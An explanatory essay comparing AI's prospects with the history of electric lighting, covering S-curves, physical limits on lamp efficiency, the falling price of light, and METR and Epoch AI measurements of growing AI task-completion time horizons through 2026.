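# Is AI Like the Light Bulb? Exponential Capability Growth, Saturation and the History of Electricity

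## What people mean when they compare AI to the light bulb

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, answer questions, prove theorems and do office work that used to need a trained person. Economists and businesspeople disagree about how quickly this will change the economy, and often cite the history of electricity to support their views. Electric light went on sale around 1880 as a marvel. Over the next half-century it became ordinary, while electric motors changed how factories, farms and homes ran. Some people expect AI to follow the same course, starting as a novelty, improving in small steps and eventually becoming a cheap service that nobody thinks about. Others argue that electric light is a poor guide because the measured ability of AI systems has been doubling every few months.

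The New Zealand technology investor Rowan Simpson (2025), in *Invisible technology*, begins with Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan, which opened in 1882 with 82 customers nearby. Some people saw electric light as a cleaner, safer gas lamp and others saw it as the start of a new age. Simpson thinks both were right. For the next two decades electricity stayed mostly in wealthy neighbourhoods, and many businesses kept using gas. Electric milk separators and shearing machines did not change farming in New Zealand until the 1920s and 1930s. Simpson expects people to overrate AI in the short run and underrate it in the long run. He also expects them to stop using the word "AI". Early firms put "electric" in their names to seem modern, but nobody now calls a café a technology company because it has an electric espresso machine. People can stop mentioning a technology whether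 it changed everything or very little, so the word's disappearance would not show how large AI's effect had been.

In *The AI bubble debate misses the point*, Rob Thomas (2025) draws a lesson for managers from the light bulb. Factories in the late 1800s first replaced gas lamps with bulbs, which made rooms brighter and safer, but the large gain came later, when owners rearranged production around electric motors. Thomas calls chatbots "our light bulbs" and writes that most companies have yet to do the equivalent of rebuilding the factory. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he leads IBM's software business, which sells such rebuilding. He cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 80% of companies reported no meaningful effect of AI on their profits. He attributes this to companies being stuck at the light-bulb stage, but the survey would have had the same result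 if AI had little to offer.

Eight years earlier, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had used the comparison to predict much faster change. His slogan was "AI is the new electricity", and in insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) he supports it by listing what electricity changed: agriculture, transport, communication and manufacturing. At Stanford, as Lynch (2017) reported, he said he could hardly think of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years". His comparison drew on the breadth of electrification but left out how long it took.

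Nine years later, the forecast looks half right. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity to knowledge work, which makes up roughly half of the American economy. But he used it only for searches and a seating chart during several weeks away for his wedding, and he finds few direct effects so far on family life, food, transport or entertainment. He calls the period up to now the first half-decade of AI's fifty-year spread through firms and households.

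Economists tend to take that slowness as the lesson of electricity's history. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM is his shorthand for modern advanced machine-learning models), Brad DeLong writes that inventors had the dynamo, an early generator, in the 1870s, but factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around it. He expects the same of AI. He also dismisses AI assistants as "glorified autocomplete engines". Newer models have outgrown that description, but his point about factories doesn't depend on it, because the need to reorganise can delay the gains from a good technology too. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Niall Kishtainy (2025) agrees about the delay but doubts that its length is fixed. The gains from steam came only after 1830, those from computers came faster, and he thinks those from AI will probably also come faster than those from older technologies.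 If he is right, we can't use the history of the dynamo to predict when the gains from AI will come.

People applied the comparison to the internet before they applied it to AI. After the dot-com crash, Jeff Bezos (2003) compared the internet to the electric industry in *The electricity metaphor for the web's future*. He rejected the comparison to a gold rush because a gold rush ends with the last nugget. He said the light bulb "wired the world" because companies tore up the streets to sell lighting, and appliances later ran on the same wires. Early owners of washing machines screwed the cord into a light socket because nobody had yet invented the wall outlet. Ridyard (2026) noted in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was still comparing AI to electricity that year.

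The meaning of the comparison depends largely on which part of the history a writer has in mind. Thomas and Bezos treat the bulb as a modest first application, with the more important developments coming later. Rob Tow goes further in *What Do You Think About AI?* (2026), arguing that an observer in 1880 could look at Edison's lamp and predict better lamps, but could not have predicted radio. On that reading, the light bulb is a reason to expect surprises. It is a reason to expect calm only if AI resembles the lamp itself, or if the history of electricity as a whole was slow and tame enough to reassure us.

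### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the sceptical case in full. The strongest version that one can build from the history runs as follows.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, as electricity was.
2. General-purpose technologies improve quickly at first and then in ever smaller steps.
3. They spread slowly, because the people who use them must reorganise their work.
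4. Their boost to economic growth fades once the market is full.
5. They end as cheap utilities: standardised services, like mains electricity, which customers buy by the metered unit without caring how anyone makes them.

Therefore AI will not transform the world within a few years.

The term in premise 1 has a standard meaning, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave it in the 1990s. A general-purpose technology meets three criteria:

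- Pervasiveness: it spreads to most sectors of the economy.
- Improvement: it keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- Innovation spawning: it makes it easier to invent and produce new goods and processes.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives a similar one-sentence definition and includes steam engines, the factory system, chemical engineering and the internet among its examples. Electricity easily qualifies as a general purpose technology, but a lamp alone is a product for making light and would probably not meet the third criterion. Kishtainy thinks AI probably qualifies because it opens new ways of producing things in many fields, and he adds that it offers new ways of coming up with ideas. Economists call such a technology the invention of a method of invention.

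The first two premises are in tension. A general-purpose technology keeps improving by definition, but under premise 2 the improvement tails off. Both can be true if the improvements get smaller without ever stopping, or if one product levels off while the wider technology moves on, as electricity moved on from lamps to motors and then to radio. In the second case, anyone who applies premise 2 to AI has to specify which AI product corresponds to the lamp. If it is the chatbot, chatbots could stop improving while the rest of AI kept advancing.

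The premises also differ in how much they support the conclusion. Premise 3 is nearly enough alone: if firms need decades to reorganise, a few years will not be enough, however good the technology gets. Premise 2 is meant to rule out the obvious objection that a capable enough AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Premises 4 and 5 describe a saturated market, which normally comes long after the "few years" in the conclusion. Both could be true of an AI that had already remade the economy. They support a separate, longer-run claim that AI will end up as one more ordinary input to production.

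Premises 2 to 5 also generalise about a very small class of technologies. The National Science Board names seven, and three of those (semiconductors, digital technology and the internet) overlap heavily. Patterns that hold across so few cases deserve some weight, but they are far from being laws.

### The rival claim

The opposing claim is that AI capability is growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Capability here means what an AI system can do when tested, not how many people use it or how much it earns. The best-known evidence for the claim is growth in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. Proponents add that growth may speed up because AI systems are beginning to help build their successors.

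Defenders of this claim need growth to last only until AI can do most of what people can do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate depends on whether AI keeps acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range, and suggests that developers could pay enough people to be recorded doing a task, then use the recordings in the next training run. This is a reason to doubt that any particular task is permanently out of reach, but it doesn't show how fast AI will acquire new abilities, which is the point in dispute for the next few years.

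AI has advanced startlingly fast in mathematics. OpenAI released more than seven hundred mathematical papers on 6 October 2026, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, followed on 20 November. In *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, the mathematician Lin Lin (2026) writes that the machines behind this work now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived, and expects AI that designs better versions of itself to arrive soon. Lin also compares AI to electricity, and asks what will happen to education, science and work if intelligence becomes as easy to get. Lin concedes that experimental scientists feel very differently about how close all this is. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) treats this kind of self-improvement as a possible exception to the view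 he shares with Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity as normal.

The mathematics of the two positions is short. Exponential growth follows

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting value and $d$ is the doubling time. With a start of 1 and a doubling time of six months, $x$ reaches 4 after one year, 64 after three years and 1,024 after five.

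The usual model for premise 2 is the S-curve, or logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the initial growth rate, and $t_m$ is the inflection point, when the curve reaches half the ceiling and stops steepening. The quantity $x$ grows at the rate $r\,x\,(1 - x/K)$. While $x$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of $\ln 2 / r$. As $x$ nears $K$, the bracket falls towards zero, and so does the growth rate. Suppose the ceiling is 100, the early doubling time is one year ($r \approx 0.69$) and the inflection point falls in year 5. The curve then starts at about 3 and reaches 20 in year 3, 50 in year 5, 80 in year 7 and 97 in year 10. An exponential with the same start and doubling time would be above 3,000 in year 10.

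Growth can reach a ceiling without slowing down first. Stephen Toback's *The AI Bottle* (2026) retells an illustration by the physicist Albert Bartlett, in which bacteria double every minute until they fill a bottle at noon. At five minutes to noon, the bottle is still 97% empty, since five halvings of a full bottle leave about 3%. The long tail of small refinements in premise 2 is therefore a separate assumption from the existence of a limit.

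Suppose an accelerating trend takes six months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of $6 / (1 - 0.9) = 60$ months, so the quantity would become infinite within five years. Since no real quantity does that, an accelerating trend has to end at some point, and people who expect one are predicting how far it will go before then.

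### Five things that can level off

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "mature", which people apply to at least five different quantities.

| Quantity | For electric light and power | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Light from each unit of power | Difficulty or length of the tasks a system completes |
| Price | Cost of an hour of light | Cost of a given piece of work |
| Adoption | Share of homes and factories with a supply | Share of people and firms using it, and how heavily |
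| Attention | Crowds, headlines, "electric" in company names | Headlines, "AI" in company names |
| Contribution to growth | What it adds each year to the growth of output per hour | The same |

A technology can level off by one measure while it keeps growing by another. A lamp that gets no better can still reach more homes every year. Crowds stopped gathering at electrically lit shop windows generations ago, but carmakers are still moving from petrol to electric motors. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic, 2005) compares the electrification of the United States, dated from 1894 to 1930, with the era of information technology that began in 1971. Electricity spread faster and more evenly across industries, while the relative price of information technology fell much faster. In both eras, growth in output per hour tended to be lower than at other times, with a slowdown at the start, even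 as the new technology spread through the economy.

Sorted this way, premise 2 is about performance, premise 3 about adoption, premise 4 about the contribution to growth, and premise 5 about price and attention. The rival claim is about performance alone, so it directly contradicts only premise 2. A survey in which few firms profit from AI is therefore not evidence against exponential growth in capability, and record test scores don't show that offices have changed how they work. Lambert writes of AI's "exponential growth" and a fifty-year diffusion in the same passage and sees no conflict between them. Accepting both leaves open whether good enough AI would spread in less than fifty years.

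## How electric light improved, and where it stopped

Premise 2, fast improvement followed by ever smaller steps, is easy to test on lamps because their performance can be measured with one number, the light they give in lumens divided by the power they draw in watts. Lumens measure light according to how strongly the human eye responds to it, and a wax candle gives about 13. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* quotes some of the figures that the economist William Nordhaus collected for lamps of many periods. A candle of whale wax gave 0.1 lumens per watt and an early gas lamp about 0.25. An electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and by 1990 the ordinary bulb had reached 14.2.

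Most of that improvement came early. Tungsten filaments replaced carbon ones in the first decades of the twentieth century, and the bulb changed little after the 1930s, according to Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*. Further gains were limited because a filament shines when a current heats it, and a hot object gives off most of its energy as invisible infrared radiation. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculated that an ideal glowing object at 2,800 kelvin, about as hot as a filament, emits only 6% of its radiation as visible light and yields 15 lumens per watt. The yield rises with temperature to a peak of 96 lumens per watt at 6,640 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. Tungsten has the highest melting point of any metal, about 3,700 kelvin, but well below that it evaporates fast enough to ruin the bulb,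 so manufacturers had to trade brightness against bulb life.

Fluorescent tubes, which went on sale in 1938, avoided this limit because they don't produce their light by heating a filament. A current through mercury vapour produces ultraviolet light, which a phosphor coating on the glass turns into visible light. But each ultraviolet photon carries more than twice the energy of a visible one, and the phosphor emits at most one visible photon for each ultraviolet photon, so more than half the ultraviolet energy becomes heat.

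A light-emitting diode (LED) is a semiconductor chip that turns current directly into light of one colour. White light needs a blue component, and blue LEDs were hard to make. Most white LEDs combine a blue chip with a yellow phosphor. *Light Converting Inorganic Phosphors for White Light-Emitting Diodes* dates Shuji Nakamura's blue chip to 1993 and the first commercial white LED, from the Japanese company Nichia, to 1996. The first white LEDs gave about 5 lumens per watt, less than a tungsten bulb. The International Energy Agency's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the average LED now on sale at about 100 lumens per watt and the best at 230.

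| Design | First sold | Early lumens per watt | Later lumens per watt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filament bulb | about 1880 | 2.6 (1883) | 14.2 (1990) | Hot filaments evaporate, then melt |
| Fluorescent tube | 1938 | about 50 | about 100 | Energy lost in turning ultraviolet into visible light |
| White LED | 1996 | about 5 | 230 (best in 2026) | Losses in the chip and the phosphor |

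Premise 2 is therefore right about filament bulbs and fluorescent tubes and is becoming right about LEDs, but it is wrong about lighting as a whole over the same period. Each design followed its own S-curve, and a new design took over after the old one's curve had flattened. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that the average efficiency of all lighting in use in Britain rose from 30 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 to 25,000 in 2000, or from 0.03 to 25 lumens per watt. Candles and gas lamps both improved over that time, but people gained more by switching from one source to the next.

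The switches from one technology to the next were slow, though. Gas companies responded to the electric bulb with a much better gas lamp, and Fouquet and Pearson find that electric light became cheaper than gas only in the 1920s, more than forty years after the bulb's invention. They also find that the efficiency of British lighting changed little between the 1930s and the 1990s, although fluorescent tubes were on sale for nearly all of that time. Someone who predicted in 1935 that lamps would soon get much better would have been right about the best lamps on sale, but the typical lamp in use didn't improve much for another sixty years.

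### The limit that no lamp can pass

Murphy splits a lamp's performance into two factors:

$$\eta_L = \eta_S \times \eta_E$$

Here $\eta_L$ is lumens per watt of electricity, $\eta_E$ is the share of electrical power that comes out as light, and $\eta_S$ is lumens per watt of that light. A compact fluorescent bulb he measured had an $\eta_S$ of 349 but turned only about 16% of its power into light, which gives 56 lumens per watt of electricity.

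Since $\eta_E$ cannot exceed 1, the ceiling is $\eta_S$, which depends on colour. The eye is most sensitive to green light at 555 nanometres, which gives 683 lumens per watt. No lamp can exceed that, and a lamp that reached it would make everything look green. For light that people accept as white, Murphy puts the maximum between 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how warm the light is and how faithfully it has to show colours. He cites a calculation that reaches 408 with four exact wavelengths, but small errors in their balance spoil the colours.

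The best LEDs on sale can therefore improve by a factor of only about 1.6 before they reach 370 lumens per watt, whereas the best electric lamp has improved by a factor of nearly 90 since 1883. LEDs with the usual phosphor design will probably stop improving sooner. LightNOW's *A look at the color mixed white LED future* (2022) puts their practical limit at about 250 lumens per watt, compared with 325 for lamps that mix light from LEDs of several colours and need no phosphor. *Lighting Systems based on LEDs* (Zissis and Canale, 2019) states that innovations in LED chips had become increasingly rare since 2015.

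Engineers have misjudged this kind of practical limit before. Some treated 200 lumens per watt as the theoretical maximum for a white LED until the American manufacturer Cree passed it in 2010, and *Laser-Based Lighting* mentions records above 300. The limits they exceeded were estimates of what a particular design could do, but better engineering won't raise Murphy's limits because they follow from the definition of the lumen and the eye's sensitivity.

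Cost can also make a product's efficiency level off well short of any physical limit. *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities*, a report for the US Department of Energy (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), compared the more efficient LED products on sale over a decade. Household bulbs went from 69 to 92 lumens per watt, while office ceiling panels went from 72 to 131. A cheap bulb contains fewer LEDs and drives each one harder, which wastes power, but most buyers seem to accept that for the lower price.

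### Haitz's law

Lighting has its own well-known exponential trend, called Haitz's law. Roland Haitz, who ran semiconductor research at Hewlett-Packard, spent years collecting the prices and light output of LEDs. In a tribute published by Sandia National Laboratories (2021), one of his co-authors recalls how they plotted the figures on a logarithmic scale and extrapolated them. According to the law, as given in Compound Semiconductor's *LEDs Two Decades Of Glorious Growth*, the cost per lumen falls by 90% and the light from one LED package rises twentyfold every decade. At those rates, output doubles about every 2.3 years and cost halves about every three.

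Weinold, in *The flaws in Haitz's law*, points out that early LED packages held one chip while many later ones hold several, so charts of light per package that mix the two exaggerate how much the chips themselves improved. Light per package has no obvious ceiling, because manufacturers can always add another chip, but light per watt does. Weinold prefers to track light per watt, and finds that it rose by about 13% a year in the best white LEDs. At that rate, LEDs would go from today's 230 lumens per watt to more than 370 in less than four years, so growth has to slow soon.

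Percentage growth in LED efficiency may already have been slowing. Weinold and two colleagues later studied LEDs from 2003 to 2020, and Inside Lighting's *Six Core Insights from the LED Revolution* (2025) reports their estimate that efficiency rose by about 10 lumens per watt each year. That is a 29% gain for an LED producing 35 lumens per watt, but only 5% for one producing 200. They also found that several of the losses inside an LED were within ten percentage points of their physical limits. Over the same years, the cost of making a typical LED package fell from $1.11 to $0.05, mainly because of larger production runs and better manufacturing.

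### The price of light

The cost of lighting a room depends on fuel prices and wages as well as on the lamp. Nordhaus wanted a price for the light itself. In the mid-1990s he burned 9 kilograms of firewood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a meter, as Tim Harford recounts in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. From such measurements Nordhaus could calculate how much fuel it took to produce 1,000 lumen-hours, which is what a modern bulb gives in a little under an hour. Dividing the price of that fuel by the hourly wage gives the number of hours someone had to work to buy the light. This makes it possible to compare ancient Babylon with modern America without converting currencies.

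For people who had to gather wood, 1,000 lumen-hours took about 58 hours of work. Harford calculates how much light 60 hours of work would provide at different times. A wood fire gave the equivalent of 54 minutes of light from a modern bulb. By 1900 the same work bought ten days of continuous light from a carbon-filament bulb, by 1920 more than five months from a tungsten one, and by 1990 ten years. Compact fluorescent bulbs raised this to 52 years soon afterwards. The amount of light therefore grew about fifteenfold between 1900 and 1920, about 24-fold over the next seventy years, and then fivefold in a couple of years. Conventional statistics missed most of this growth because they followed the prices of lamps and fuel. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, estimated that they had understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of 900 to 1,600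 since the start of the nineteenth century.

Fouquet and Pearson tracked the price of light in Britain and how much of it people used. The last column shows the product of the two, which is what an average person spent on light in a year.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Use per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Spending per person (£ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 9 |
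| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 34 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 64 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 56 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 13,000 | 33 |

In the nineteenth century light became about thirty times cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that their spending rose sevenfold. In the twentieth century light became a hundred times cheaper and spending fell by half, although incomes had risen fivefold. Spending on light was about 2% of an average income in 1900 and 0.2% in 2000.

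Economists describe such responses with elasticities, the percentage by which use changes when price or income changes by 1%. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a 10% fall in price led to 17% more use in the 1860s, but only 4% to 8% more through most of the twentieth century. A 10% rise in income led to about 35% more use at the peak in the 1890s and about 3% more in 2000. They attribute these changes to demand for light bright enough to work, study and meet by after dark, which people wanted badly until it became ordinary. They warn that the estimates may partly reflect their statistical method, and they discarded some implausible results for the 1850s and 1860s. The raw figures in the table, which don't depend on these estimates, show the same change.

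The price of light depends on the price of electricity as well as the efficiency of lamps. Between 1950 and 2000 the price of light fell sevenfold, even though the lamps in use hardly improved until the 1990s, so most of the fall must have come from cheaper electricity. Since then, more expensive electricity seems to have offset most of the gain from LEDs, which had spread widely by 2023. Our World in Data puts the price of light that year at £2.15, barely below the figure for 2000 in the older series.

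The world's demand for light is still not saturated. The IEA reports that electricity use for lighting buildings has stayed roughly level over the past decade, and that indoor lighting would use about 70% more electricity if lamps had not improved. These figures imply that people use roughly 70% more indoor light than they did ten years ago, while floor space has grown by a little over 20%.

### Whether AI has a ceiling

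Nobody has a unit of useful intelligence comparable to the lumen, or a law of physics that caps it. Physics does limit computing. An ordinary computer must use at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy to erase one bit of information, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature, which is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. But no formula relates the number of computer operations to the quality of the answers, and a better method can reach the same answer with far fewer operations. Human ability isn't a ceiling either. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s and kept improving for decades.

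The need for intelligence may also be harder to satisfy than the need for light. A room can be too bright, but answering one research question usually raises others. In lawsuits, financial trading and computer security, an answer is worth more if it is better than the other side's, so each improvement by one side gives the other a reason to buy more intelligence. Still, the present demand for AI is weak evidence that the demand will last, since a Victorian economist with Fouquet and Pearson's figures for 1890 could have concluded that the demand for light was unlimited.

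The case for a ceiling is strongest for single tasks. A cleverer machine cannot improve on a correct sum, for example. Sorting a list also has a known mathematical limit. Any method that works by comparing pairs of items needs at least 18.5 million comparisons to guarantee that it can sort a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, needs fewer than 19 million, so even the best possible AI could save less than 3% of the comparisons. In other tasks, the obstacle is outside the machine. Small errors in today's weather measurements grow until they make a detailed forecast useless after about two weeks, and a more intelligent AI would still lack the missing measurements.

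However, when a system already does a task almost perfectly, further improvement can still matter a lot if the task is one step in a longer job. Suppose a job has 100 steps, an error in any of them ruins it, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point and might call the technology mature.

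Limits on single tasks therefore give little reason to expect AI as a whole to level off soon. Sorting has been close to its limit since 1945, yet computers became useful for thousands of other things. The long wait between one good type of lamp and the next is a better argument for a slowdown. If today's AI designs level off, their successors might take decades to replace them, as happened with lighting in British homes, or might arrive within a year. Nobody can calculate how much room AI has left to improve, whereas a lighting engineer can calculate that the best white LEDs can improve by less than a factor of two.

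## How the growth of AI capability is measured

Scores on a fixed test are a poor substitute for a unit like the lumen because they can't pass 100%, so they eventually level off even if AI systems keep improving. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has no such limit. Most of the task-length measurements behind the claim of exponential growth come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

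### From human timings to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times as fast.

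The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. The professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, the researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how a probability depends on another quantity. In this case, the probability of success depends on the logarithm of the task's length:

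$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon.

OpenAI's o3, the best system in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The task length at which systems succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If the ratio for o3 was five, it succeeded 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks, which makes $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln 5 \approx 0.86$. The formula then gives o3 an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task, 34% on a four-hour task and 22% on an eight-hour one, so its success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer.

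METR (2026) stressed in a note on the method's limitations that a two-hour horizon refers to the human labour a system can replace, not to how long the system can work alone, and that the system itself usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

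### The series from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues measured horizons from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. The horizon therefore doubled between eleven and twelve times in a little over six years. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. An exponential fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic function, although an S-curve can also fit the same points. The horizon of o3 was above the trend, so growth may have sped up since 2024.

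METR then began to run out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that this left the model's time horizon without a firm upper bound, so nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

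In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's next notable entry was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

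On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

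| System | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
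| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | | Faisal |

The change in doubling time matters because a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The faster rate is at least consistent with the table, where the horizon rises from under five hours in November 2025 to about 40 hours the following autumn, which is three doublings in about ten months. However, METR changed its tasks in between and had to estimate the length of many of the longest ones, because timing people on them would take too long and cost too much. Errors in the horizons also tend to affect all systems in the same direction, since an unusually easy set of tasks makes every system look more capable. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the slope of their trend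 more than the horizon of any one system.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures progress without timing anyone. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, by estimating an ability for each system and a difficulty for each benchmark. In simplified form, the expected score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

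$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the system's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. When systems approach full marks on one benchmark, harder ones can take its place on the same scale. METR has to find new long tasks for itself, but Epoch AI can draw on everyone else's tests.

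The disadvantage is that the index has no natural unit. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, but the zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call that system 10% more capable than one that scored 140, or to ask when the index will double. Rates of increase can still be compared. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

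The two formulas have the same form, with METR's $\log h$ in place of ability and $\log t$ in place of difficulty. If a system's ability rises by the same amount every year, its progress is therefore a straight line on a scale like Epoch AI's and an exponential in METR's hours. Whether we call progress steady or explosive depends partly on the unit. METR's hours would be enough to decide between the two descriptions if each doubling in human time made a task harder by the same amount, which can be tested.

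### Whether every doubling is an equal step

METR's regression assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's did.

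Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 4 minutes. The best systems therefore crossed the flat stretch in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, and some of their growth in that period was easier than it looks on METR's chart. Later systems are beyond that stretch, where METR's assumption holds fairly well, but the data that Nguyen and Fithian used end in May 2026, before METR added its longest tasks. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but they object to reading every doubling as the same amount of progress.

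Another weakness is in the human timings. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, even if only a few people succeeded at it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures to include that uncertainty. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because multiplying every task's length by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number and leaves the doubling time unchanged. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test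 this and has asked METR for the data.

AI companies could also train their systems for the test. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out in late 2025 that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a system's horizon. A company could get them by training on similar problems in machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's larger task set reduces the effect of lucky successes but does not prevent such training. Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. It is reassuring that growth was exponential on both, but the twofold difference in speed means that no single doubling time holds even for software work.

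### Task lengths in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most office work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

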